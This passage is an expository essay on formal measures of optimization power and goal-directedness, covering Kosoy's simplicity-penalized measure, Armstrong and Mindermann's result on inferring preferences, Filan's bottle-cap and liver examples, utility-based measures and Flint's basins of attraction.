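The formula needs a goal to define "as well". When the goal is unknown, Kosoy's approach weighs each candidate utility function U by its description length K(U). *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's proposal for making an AI pursue its user's goals, gives the rule:

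P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as π, judged by U)

Taking the logarithm of both sides shows that the most probable goal is the one whose tail score minus its description length is highest.

The baseline matters here as much as the penalty for complexity. A commenter on *PreDCA* asked what happens if the baseline treats every sequence of actions as equally likely. Suppose a million-bit program can reproduce a person's brain, and the person makes ten million two-way choices. The goal "do exactly what this brain would do" scores ten million bits, minus a million for the length of its description, which leaves nine million. A more sensible goal, such as a comfortable life, might take only 10,000 bits to describe. But many other sequences of choices would serve it equally well, so it might score only two million before the penalty and rank below the absurd goal.

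Any system looks like a strong optimizer if its goal is taken to be doing exactly what it does. A simplicity prior solves this by subtracting the length of the goal's description from the score. Suppose a brain's program is a million bits long. The goal of copying that program exactly can score at most about a million bits, and describing the goal takes about a million bits, so the two cancel. Now suppose the shortest policy that achieves an equally comfortable life is 900,000 bits long, and the goal of living comfortably takes 10,000 bits to describe. That goal keeps a score of 890,000 bits.

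Kosoy's fuller definition also charges for the beliefs that an observer ascribes to the system. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by ζ and U, satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

C(π′) is the complexity of the rival policy, counting both the length of its program and the computation it needs. D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the KL divergence of the ascribed beliefs from a simplicity prior ζ₀ over possible environments. Without this term, an observer could explain any behaviour by claiming that the system expects disaster if it does anything else. C(U) is the penalty for the goal, and g is the complexity left over.

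Suppose every policy that wins at chess as often as a certain engine has a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. If the goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the beliefs take 500, the engine has a g of at least 8,500. The contrived goal "make the moves this engine makes" must include a description of the engine, so it takes about 10,000 bits to describe, and g is zero or below.

Most policies have no goal that passes this test. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most lookup tables, which list an action for every situation, are incompressible. Among tables that list one of two actions for each of 1,000 situations, fewer than one in 1,024 has a description shorter than 990 bits.

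The definition counts the logarithm of computing time, so trying all 2ⁿ possibilities counts about as much as writing n bits into the program. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of this research, objected that a related measure based on program length alone would give low scores to very capable optimizers, because a few lines of code can specify an extremely long search. Kosoy agreed, and expects the version that ignores computing time to serve only as a toy model.

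### The charge depends on the language

Each description length also depends on the language used. In the original language, "as many heads as possible" takes 5 bits to describe. We can change that language so that the single symbol 0 means the random-looking sequence and every other description starts with an extra 1. The random-looking sequence then takes 1 bit to describe, which leaves 29 of its 30 bits. The run of heads takes 6 bits, which leaves 24, so the ranking reverses.

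An observer who invents this language after the tosses is still making a choice after the fact, but of the language instead of the ordering. The limit of 1/1024 holds if the observer chooses any language beforehand, but two observers who do this can still disagree about which goal is simple. Their description lengths differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. If this program is a thousand bits long, the difference hardly matters for a score of a million bits but can reverse any conclusion about 30 tosses. The program is far longer for some pairs of languages, which is a problem for universal priors in general.

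### One behaviour, many goals

Even in a sensible language, the shortest explanation may have the wrong goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by watching them. They assume the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The AI has to split this behaviour into a reward function, which gives each action in each state a value, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases.

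For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an AI that doesn't know the reward function. Whatever the AI does, some possible reward function makes its regret, the value it loses compared with the best policy, at least half of the worst possible regret.

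One would expect a preference for simple explanations to help, as it did with the coin. But several absurd pairs are also simple:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and does what the person does | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
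| The person's real planner, reversed | The person's real reward function with every sign reversed |

Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The first three pairs consist of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum complexity. In the last pair, the person hates everything they seem to like and always fails to avoid it. This pair adds only two reversals to the real pair, so it is about as complex.

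These results hold in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the results fail in a language that gives the real pair a one-symbol name. They also conjecture that the real pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of human bias needs so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so a realistic pair must include information about whoever judges the behaviour. The result for the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture, and that pair is enough to reverse the whole preference ordering.

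Kosoy's measure avoids all four pairs only by assuming more about the planner. It is based on finding a goal that the system achieves unusually well, so a system that perfectly frustrates its own goals scores nothing. Assuming that a system is good at achieving its goals is reasonable for a strong chess engine, but doubtful for people, who often fail to achieve what they want.

A commenter on *PreDCA* gave an example in which one candidate goal is a certain chemical state in people's brains and another is happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser. An average person serves both about equally well, so the formula assigns a higher probability to the chemical state because it is simpler to describe. If its description is 100 bits shorter, it is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable.

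Kosoy conjectured that a perfectly capable agent's utility function is essentially unique. Commenters on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* found counterexamples. For example, an agent's behaviour remains optimal if one lowers the value of everything that follows an action it never takes. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated, but still hopes that a modified version is true.

### What could narrow the choice

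Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

Researchers often assume a particular kind of planner, such as a person who chooses better actions more often than worse ones but makes random mistakes. This excludes the reversed planner, but human mistakes are often systematic, and under this assumption a person who repeats the same error will look as if they wanted the result. Other models include specific limits, such as short-sighted planning. If we know that a chess player looks only three moves ahead, a move that loses the queen five moves later doesn't suggest that they wanted to lose it. This works only as far as we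 know the limits. A chess program's limits may be in its code, but a person's are part of what the observer is trying to find out.

Changing the measure of simplicity helps much less. Including computing time doesn't rule out the first absurd pair, which runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, also fails because each of the first three pairs has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude those three pairs, but a combination that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

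Looking inside the system can also help identify its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting as if he does, and Alice calls. Her call fits two goals that rank the outcomes in opposite ways. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. She wants the money if her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, but wants to lose if it estimates Bob's chances from his behaviour and calls when he seems likely to win. This inference only works if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

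### A bottle cap and a liver

In 2018, the AI researcher Daniel Filan published two examples that show how these remedies differ. A cap makes water much more likely to stay in a bottle, yet it is just a rigid object. Filan's liver keeps Filan alive and able to earn money. It is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise Filan's bank balance much further, but it still seems wrong to say that the liver is trying to maximize the balance.

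Under the tail measure, with removal as the baseline, both objects score well. Subtracting a penalty for the length of the goal's description doesn't change this for long, because "keep the water in" is short and the penalty stays the same while every further bottle adds to the score. The bank balance also takes only a few words to describe.

Yudkowsky's second condition excludes the cap, because describing it as "a rigid object of a certain shape" is enough to predict everything it does. Filan was uneasy about this answer, since a system could be an optimizer even if its behaviour were easy to predict from its source code. The answer also works less well for the liver, whose chemistry takes a long time to describe. An observer who can't follow the chemistry may find it useful to treat the liver as optimizing the bank balance.

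Kosoy's measure gives the cap a score of zero, because a policy of staying put is too simple to outweigh the complexity of any goal ascribed to it. Nobody has calculated the score for a liver, but it would probably be low if the goal is money, because the ascribed beliefs would have to describe the rest of the body and how a living person earns a salary. That description could easily be longer than a description of the liver itself.

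Known limits on the planner are the clearest evidence about which preferences, if any, an object has. A bottle cap can't respond to anything, so the only planner that fits it is the one that ignores rewards. Filan's liver responds to the chemistry of his blood but gets no information about his bank account. If his salary went to someone else, the liver would work as before. This rules out his bank balance as the liver's goal but leaves goals such as keeping blood sugar steady.

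| Remedy | Cap keeping water in | Liver raising the bank balance |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the goal only | Accepts the goal | Accepts the goal |
| Also require that no description without goals does better | Rejects it | May accept it |
| Kosoy's measure | Rejects it | Probably rejects it |
| Known limits on the planner | Rejects it | Rejects it |

One reader objected that the cap and the liver are both products of real optimizers, a designer and natural selection, and suggested calling them "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan replied that, by that definition, the earth's crust would also be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader imagined a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms, which would keep the water in under far more circumstances than an ordinary cap. Flint later gave Filan a similar answer. Filan thought a definition should refer to the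 algorithm inside a system, so that someone could recognize an optimizer before running it, but in a later review reported knowing of no definition that did this.

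## Does it help to use how much better an outcome is, and not only its rank?

Even an agreed preference ordering leaves out how far apart the outcomes are, and this can decide which of two optimizers is more useful. In the earlier example, the cautious optimizer always produces the middle outcome b, and the risky one produces the worst outcome a or the best outcome c with equal probability. If a, b and c have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the cautious optimizer has an expected utility (the average weighted by probability) of 3, and the risky one has 2. With a uniform baseline, the tail measure reverses this ranking, giving the cautious optimizer 0.58 bits and the risky one 0.79. If b were worth 1 instead of 3, the risky optimizer would have the higher expected utility, but neither tail score would change.

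The AI researcher Alex Altair described a related problem in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). Two prospectors might each find gold worth a million dollars, in valleys where one prospector in 1,024 does at least as well by luck. Both score 10 bits, even if the best possible find was worth 1.1 million in one valley and a billion in the other. Altair thought an optimizer was less impressive if it missed a much better outcome. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong similarly argued that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

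A small change in utility can also change the score sharply when two outcomes are nearly tied. If outcomes a, b and c have utilities of 2.99, 3 and 4, b scores 0.58 bits. If the utility of a rises by 0.01, a and b tie for worst and b's score drops to zero.

### Utilities have no natural zero or unit

The usual case for utilities rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. But those choices don't determine the function's zero point or unit, so utilities of 100, 130 and 140 represent them as well as 0, 3 and 4. The cautious optimizer improves on the uniform baseline by 0.67 on the smaller scale and by 6.7 on the larger one. Only ratios of differences are meaningful. For example, b lies three quarters of the way from a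 to c on both scales.

A measure based on utility therefore has to get its zero and its unit from somewhere else. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries the worst outcome. It replaces the tail probability of x with the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as x, counted from the worst outcome w:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u(w)) for y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u(w)) for all y ]

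Adding a constant to the utilities or changing their unit does not change this ratio. But b now scores 0 bits, because a contributes nothing and b and c make up the whole sum. Outcome c makes up 4/7 of it and scores 0.81 bits. The cautious optimizer therefore scores 0 bits and the risky one 0.40, so they are still ranked in the wrong order.

The formula is fragile because the score also depends on outcomes that never happen. Adding a terrible outcome with zero probability moves the score towards the tail score, and doesn't make it arbitrarily low as the post claims. If we add such an outcome with a utility of −1,000, the scores of b and c rise to 0.58 and 1.58 bits, which are almost exactly their tail scores. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are nearly equal when measured from −1,000, so each outcome counts almost entirely by its probability.

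A commenter proposed measuring from the status quo instead, so that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 gets more credit than a millionaire who does nothing. MacDermott replied that the formula would then divide by zero, because gains and losses around the baseline average cancel out. Measuring from a single default outcome doesn't work either. If b is the default, the outcomes contribute in the ratio −3 : 0 : 1, so the share for c is −1/2, which has no real logarithm.

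### Standard deviations and rates of change

Other commenters dropped the logarithm. One proposal is to divide the gain in expected utility over the baseline by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. In the example the standard deviation is 1.70, so the cautious optimizer scores 0.39 and the risky one −0.20. The optimizers are now in the same order as their expected utilities, and outcomes with zero probability have no effect on the score.

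Rare disasters still change the score. If the baseline includes a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome with a utility of −1,000,000, the standard deviation rises to about 1,000 and the cautious optimizer's score drops to 0.0017, even though it does the same thing as before and also avoids the disaster. The same commenter suggested dividing by the largest possible gain, so that a perfect optimizer scores 1. The cautious optimizer then scores 0.4, but including an impossible outcome with a utility of 1,000 would cut this to less than 0.001.

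Altair's proposal in 2012 was a rate of change:

OP = (change in expected utility per unit of time) ÷ |expected utility|

The score has the same sign as the change in utility, and a constant positive score means that utility grows exponentially. Altair wanted both properties, the second because optimizers can improve themselves and get increasing returns. A commenter argued instead that exponential growth in utility should require increasing optimization power, and preferred the plain rate of change as the measure.

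Altair's version depends on where we set zero utility. If utility rises from 100 to 105 in a year, it grows by 5%. If we add 900 to every utility, the same rise is from 1,000 to 1,005, which is only 0.5%. Altair saw this and suggested a natural zero, the state of having no resources, in which an optimizer can't do anything. But a parent who would give up everything, including their life, to save a child ranks some outcomes without resources above many outcomes with plenty. Having no resources can therefore fall anywhere in a preference ordering, not only at the bottom.

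### Converting utilities into bits

The researcher John Wentworth found an exact link between utilities and bits. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, describes optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits it takes to record the system's state in a particular code. The code comes from a probability distribution m that gives more weight to better outcomes:

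m(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

An ideal code for m uses −log₂ m(x) bits for outcome x, so each additional unit of utility makes the record one bit shorter.

| Outcome | Utility | m | Bits to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| b | 3 | 0.32 | 1.64 |
| c | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Results from the uniform baseline take 2.31 bits to encode on average, and the cautious optimizer's take 1.64. The difference of 0.67 bits equals the cautious optimizer's gain in expected utility. The risky optimizer's results take 2.64 bits. Such an average is always the sum of the entropy of the results, which measures how unpredictable they are, and their KL divergence from m. The divergence is 1.64 bits for both optimizers, but the risky one's results also have one bit of entropy, the same as a fair coin toss.

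Wentworth's equivalence is correct, but it doesn't supply a unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that the bits are the original units of utility, renamed. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 leaves the preferences the same, but the cautious optimizer then saves 1.33 bits. A commenter thought that real systems might have a natural scale, because they choose better options more often but not always. MacDermott asked where that scale would come from. An observer could estimate it from the system's choices, but an erratic system would then get smaller utilities than a consistent one with the same goal.

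Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* had already suggested a way to keep bits without choosing a unit, which is to rank whole plans by expected utility and ask how improbable it is that a plan would do so well. Suppose there are four equally likely plans: getting a, b or c for certain, or taking the risky lottery. Two of the four do at least as well as b for certain, so that plan scores 1 bit. Three do at least as well as the lottery, so it scores 0.42 bits. This ranks the two correctly, but it requires a baseline over plans, and once the plans are ranked, the size of the gaps between them doesn't affect the score.

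### Six requirements and what they leave

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, set out what a utility-based measure should do and asked whether anything could do it. The score depends on the baseline p, the distribution of results q with the optimizer at work, and the utility function u. They list six formal requirements:

1. Continuity: small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
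2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if q has the same expected utility as p, the score is zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two results compared with the same baseline, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
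6. Convex-linearity: an optimizer that tosses a coin to choose between two ways of acting gets the average of their scores.

Convex-linearity means that we can give each outcome its own score and average the scores, as the tail measure does. The seventh requirement, which is informal, is that a measure should be "interesting and not weird", meaning that it should lead to insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions, much as Claude Shannon's measure of information did for probabilities.

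Proposition 1 of the post shows that the six formal requirements leave only one kind of measure:

OP = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / k

E_q[u] and E_p[u] are the expected utilities with the optimizer and under the baseline. The positive number k sets the unit and can depend on the baseline and the preferences.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which means that the score is the average over q of some function f(x). The two invariance requirements ensure that f depends only on the preferences and the baseline, not on which numbers express the preferences. By strict monotonicity, ranking lotteries by their average f gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem f can differ from u only in its zero and unit. Unchanged expected utility scores zero, so f must average zero under the baseline. This fixes the zero and leaves only the unit k undetermined.

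The result needs one exception, for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. Such a person has a constant utility function, which must score zero. By requirement 2, shrinking any other utility function towards a constant never changes its score, so continuity at the constant would force every score to be zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation and dividing by the largest possible gain are two choices of k. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concede that a subtler k might give an interesting measure, but they consider the proposition moderately strong evidence against this. The proposition does not apply to the tail measure because that measure meets only requirements 2, 3 and 6.

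A commenter questioned requirements 4 and 5. Suppose someone who wants to maximize their income can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Strict monotonicity requires the robbery to score lower, even though it is harder to do. MacDermott replied that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, but agreed that measuring difficulty is also reasonable. The two aims conflict, since a measure that satisfies requirement 5 can't also score outcomes by how hard they are to achieve.

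### The least disturbance that would do as well

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts with a way to measure how much an action disturbs the world, whatever the goal. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an equally good result. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, this is

OP = the smallest KL(p‖r) among all distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u]

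where KL(p‖r) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/r(x)). For the cautious optimizer, the closest such distribution gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. It also has an expected utility of 3, and it lies only 0.14 bits from the uniform baseline. By this measure, making b certain is an infinite disturbance, and almost all of it is wasted motion.

The result depends heavily on the direction of the KL divergence. The room-tidying robot has only two outcomes, so the closest distribution is the robot's own. The table shows the robot's score in both directions, including a case where a tidy room is far less likely by default.

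| Tidy by default | Tidy with the robot | KL(p‖q), used in the post | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2048 | 0.99 | 6.63 | 10.81 |
| 1/2048 | 0.999 | 9.95 | 10.98 |
| 1/2048 | 1 | infinite | 11.00 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.99 | 6.64 | 39.38 |

In the post's direction, the score depends almost entirely on how often the robot fails. It rises by 3.3 bits when failures become ten times rarer, but by only 0.01 bits when the default chance of a tidy room drops from 1/2048 to one in a trillion. In the other direction, the score depends most on how rare a tidy room is under the baseline. A robot that never fails scores 11 bits, the same as on the tail measure, because the smallest KL(r‖p) that guarantees an outcome at least as good as x equals the tail score of x.

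The post's direction suits cases where the aim is to make an outcome more reliable. The AI that wants a coin not to land heads could never score more than 1 bit on the tail measure. Under Garrabrant's measure, a precaution that works in 99% of tosses scores 2.3 bits, and one that works in 99.9999% scores 9.0. But if a room would be tidy 999,999,999 times in a billion anyway, a robot that makes tidiness certain gets an infinite score, while the same robot scores zero in a room that is always tidy. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel list the measure as continuous, which is true only away from such extremes.

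Garrabrant's formula gives zero whenever expected utility falls, so the post adds a negative part, the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the baseline level. The post states that this version is strictly monotonic, but it isn't. A distribution that gives a with probability 1/3 and b otherwise has an expected utility of 2 and scores −0.047 bits. One that gives a with probability 0.51 and c otherwise has a lower expected utility, 1.96, but scores higher, at −0.025 bits. The post also mentions a formula for deliberate harm, the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would do at least as badly as q. It depends on q only through q's expected utility, so it avoids this problem.

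The scores don't add up over time either. If one robot raises the chance of a tidy room from 1/2048 to 1/2 and another raises it from 1/2 to 0.99, they score 1.0 and 2.3 bits, but a single robot that raises it from 1/2048 to 0.99 scores 6.6 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered sequences of this kind the most promising direction for further work. MacDermott's later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead addresses how goal-directed a system is with respect to a given utility function or class of utility functions.

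For improvements on a fixed baseline, Garrabrant's measure ranks actions exactly as expected utility does. It adds a unit that doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities, but does depend on the choice of KL divergence and its direction.

### Are utilities only for agents?

Altair later concluded that utilities don't belong in a theory of optimization. Under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argued that optimization only means moving up an ordering, but an agent must also choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose the states rank A < B < C < D < E, and an agent in state C can take either a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering doesn't determine which gamble is better, so the agent needs utilities. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives an example of optimization without an agent, in which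 space probes land on a cratered planet and roll to the bottom of the craters. The probes move up the ordering "lower is better", although nothing on the planet prefers lower positions.

MacDermott wasn't sure that only agents have something like utilities. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as weights. MacDermott admitted that it would be somewhat circular to infer a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then use that function to measure the system.

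Altair's other examples are natural selection and gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce an error. Magnitudes matter in both, although neither compares lotteries. Gradient descent usually takes longer steps where the slope is steeper, and a gene spreads faster the more extra copies it leaves. The ordering describes the direction of these processes but omits these effects of magnitude.

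Altair's position is also more about what optimization is than how to measure its strength. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page of Altair's wiki for the research group Dovetail, says that an ordering only shows whether a system's path is going up. Comparing how strongly two paths go up typically takes a probability measure, or even a utility function. The wiki's general page on optimization lists expected utility as a measure of strength only for systems that contain an identifiable optimizer. Separating the definition of optimization from the measurement of its strength is sensible, but someone who wants a figure in bits still needs a baseline.

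### When to take the score

A critic of the ordering approach pointed out in 2024 that the observer is also free to choose when to judge the result. For example, suppose two robots tidy a room over five hours, and an observer ranks its state from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady robot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Thorough robot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

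The thorough robot empties the cupboards first, so it is behind for three hours and ahead for the last two. Altair's *The optimization toolbox* includes paths like this, which get worse before they get better, and notes that they may be a sign that an agent is investing. Its measures compare states over a time span the observer chooses, so a three-hour span favours the steady robot and a five-hour span favours the thorough one.

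Looking at the whole path doesn't settle the comparison between the robots, because the average ranks, 3 and 2.8, are meaningful only if all the steps between ranks are equally large. Without that assumption, the observer can compare the worst or median hour, which favours the steady robot, or the best hour, which favours the thorough one. Requiring that the room never get worse would rule out the thorough robot and every other optimizer that accepts a loss now for a gain later.

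One could use the tail measure to convert each hour's rank into bits, then add up the bits. With a uniform baseline, the steady robot scores 3.7 bits in total and the thorough one 4.3. If the baseline chances of reaching ranks 2, 3, 4 and 5 or better are instead 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, the steady robot scores 15 and the thorough one 11. The critic mainly objects that this amounts to maximizing a sum of rewards. It reintroduces the numbers that the ordering was supposed to make unnecessary, and the baseline now determines their size.

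An observer who gave each state of the room a utility from the start could take averages, but would still have to choose a horizon, meaning how many hours to count, and decide whether later hours count as much as earlier ones. They could avoid these choices by ranking entire histories of the room, or giving them utilities, but would then have to judge directly whether a tidy evening makes up for three untidy hours.

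## Does measuring robustness instead avoid the need for a baseline?

Robustness is a matter of how a system responds to disturbances, so measuring it may seem to require no estimate of what would have happened without the optimizer. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction to a smaller target set, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The system includes everything involved, so when people build a house, it includes the people as well as the bricks.

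This removes one difficulty of the tail measure. Demski's visitor had to identify the friend at the wheel as the optimizer and imagine the same journey with a different driver. Flint's definition requires neither step. An observer can close a road and see whether the car still reaches the airport.

### A program that survives an overwrite

Flint's first example is a program that calculates √2 by gradient descent. It stores an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, an estimate that starts at 1 moves to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410 on its way to 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 0.5 partway through, the estimate returns to 1.41 in seven steps. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

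Flint writes that the estimate can start at any number, but the basin is smaller. The expression is also zero at −√2, and an estimate overwritten with −1 ends up there. An estimate of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. With the same step size, every positive estimate below √7 (about 2.65) leads back to √2, but an estimate of 3 leads to −√2, and an estimate of 4 jumps to −7.2, then 64.6, and keeps growing in magnitude.

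One commenter objected that some optimizers have no intermediate states to disturb. For example, a program could find the minimum by algebra in a single pass, without keeping a running estimate. The tail measure would give it the same score as a program that keeps one, because both produce the same answer. Flint's definition can still apply to the whole computer that runs the algebra, but there is no estimate for the overwrite test to change.

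### Balls, billiards and bottle caps

A ball in a valley is a simple physical example. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target set is the lowest point or points. The ball returns to the target set if someone pushes or moves it, but not if someone turns it into a cube.

Billiard balls, by contrast, all come to rest somewhere else if a player nudges one while they are moving, so Flint concludes that the table is not an optimizing system. Filan's bottle cap is not an optimizing system either, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, which makes the target set no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside doesn't go back in. Flint thinks there is no answer to whether Filan's liver does the optimizing. A person at work, together with the economy, tends towards a higher bank balance, but asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the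 planet or the star does the orbiting.

Whether the billiard table counts as an optimizing system depends on the target set, however. If the target set is "all balls at rest", it does count. The balls come to rest from almost any combination of positions and speeds, the states with every ball at rest are a tiny part of all the possible states, and no nudge prevents the balls from reaching one. A reader of Flint's essay made the same point about satellites. A satellite never returns to its old orbit after a push, but without rockets to correct for drag, it reliably ends up as wreckage on the ground.

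The same reader imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water in but not out, so that the bottle eventually collects all the water in the room. An observer who considers only states with the water already inside would still reject this bottle as an optimizer, as Flint rejects the ordinary bottle. Defining the basin as every state from which the system reaches its target set partly solves this, because the observer can't then shrink the basin at will. But the observer still chooses the target set and the list of possible states.

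### Robustness and retargetability

Flint grades optimizing systems by robustness, which is how many dimensions one can disturb a system along without stopping it, and how large a disturbance it can take along each. A tree scores well because it can grow a new trunk even after someone cuts it down at the base.

Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can turn the system into an optimizing system with a different target set. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no microscopic change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells.

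### How small is small?

The definition requires a broad basin and a small target set, so it needs a way to measure size. An obvious score is

log₂(size of the basin ÷ size of the target set)

If every state in the basin is equally likely, the target set's share of the basin is the probability that a randomly chosen state is already on target. The score is the tail measure with a uniform baseline over the basin and an ordering with only two levels, on target and off target. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* states the equal-likelihood assumption explicitly and argues that the relevant size is a probability, not a number of states. For a basin of 1,000 states with one target state, counting states gives about 10 bits. If the system would be in that state 90% of the time anyway, using the probability gives about 0.15 bits.

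The program for √2 shows how much the choice can matter. In this example, the basin runs from 0 to √7 and the target set is all estimates within 0.001 of √2. By length, the basin is 1,323 times as large as the target set, so the score is 10.4 bits. But a computer stores only certain numbers, and in the usual double-precision format 99.9% of the stored values in this basin lie below 1. If we count stored values, the basin is about 512,000 times as large as the target set and the score is 19.0 bits.

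Counting fails for infinite sets, because even a tiny interval around √2 contains as many real numbers as the whole positive line. Measuring length instead doesn't always help. Repeatedly averaging x and 2/x leads to √2 from every positive starting number, so this method's basin is infinitely long and its score is infinite however rough an answer we accept.

An observer can also raise the score by adding irrelevant parts to the system. Suppose a program always brings an eight-bit counter to zero. The basin has 256 states and the target set has one, so the score is 8 bits. Now add k binary registers that the program resets to zero at every step. The basin grows to 2⁸⁺ᵏ states while the target set still has one, so the score rises to 8 + k bits, although the program does nothing more difficult.

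The commenter who raised this objection suggested using the simplest description of the system's states, but expected that the answer would still depend on someone's prior. We could instead let the target set include every value of the extra registers. The target set then also grows by a factor of 2ᵏ, and the score stays at 8 bits. But this means deciding that the registers don't matter, which is a judgement about preferences.

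Including every physical detail wouldn't settle the question either. In classical mechanics, the laws of a closed system preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta (Liouville's theorem). If a whole basin ends up in a target set, the target set must therefore be at least as large as the basin, so the score can't be above zero. A ball settles at the bottom of a valley only because it loses energy to the ground and air, whose molecules then carry the differences between starting points. The range of possible states narrows only in a description that leaves those molecules out.

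### Metal bars and black holes

An unevenly heated metal bar tends towards a uniform temperature from almost any starting point, and does so again if someone heats one end. The bar seems to meet Flint's definition, and one commenter cited this as a sign that the definition is too easy to satisfy.

Whether it qualifies depends on how we measure the target set. Suppose the two halves of a bar share 100 units of heat, and call the bar even if each half has between 40 and 60 units. There are 101 ways to split the total, and 21 of them are even, which gives a score of 2.3 bits. If we instead count the ways to assign each individual unit to a half, 96% are even, and the score drops to 0.05 bits. Flint uses the second kind of count for the universe as a whole. Nearly all its possible states are close to maximum disorder, so moving towards disorder makes it at most an extremely weak optimizing system.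 The reader with the one-way cap disagreed and thought a system that gets nearly everything into its target set should count as a strong optimizer.

Another example from the discussion is a galaxy with a large black hole. The hole grows from many arrangements of stars, and keeps growing if someone moves some of them. If the target set is "a very large black hole in the middle", the galaxy seems to optimize for it. Penalizing long goal descriptions doesn't exclude this target or an even temperature, since both can be described in a few words. Another reader of Flint's essay argued that much depends on whether the target set looks like a natural group of states, and that this depends on what the observer has seen before.

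The research group Dovetail accepts such cases as optimization. On its page *Defining optimization*, it classes systems with attractors (the physics term for what Flint calls target sets) as "boring optimization" and treats agents as the more interesting kind. This is consistent, but it means a tendency to return to a target set no longer distinguishes a chess program from a piece of metal.

Some goals have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible would always prefer to go faster, and Flint notes that a bank balance has no upper limit either. A later review of *The ground of optimization* criticized the definition for treating states as either good or bad. A robot that puts away 19 of 20 objects and a robot that puts away none both miss the target set "tidy". To give the first robot more credit, the observer needs a preference ordering with more than two levels.

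### Which disturbances count?

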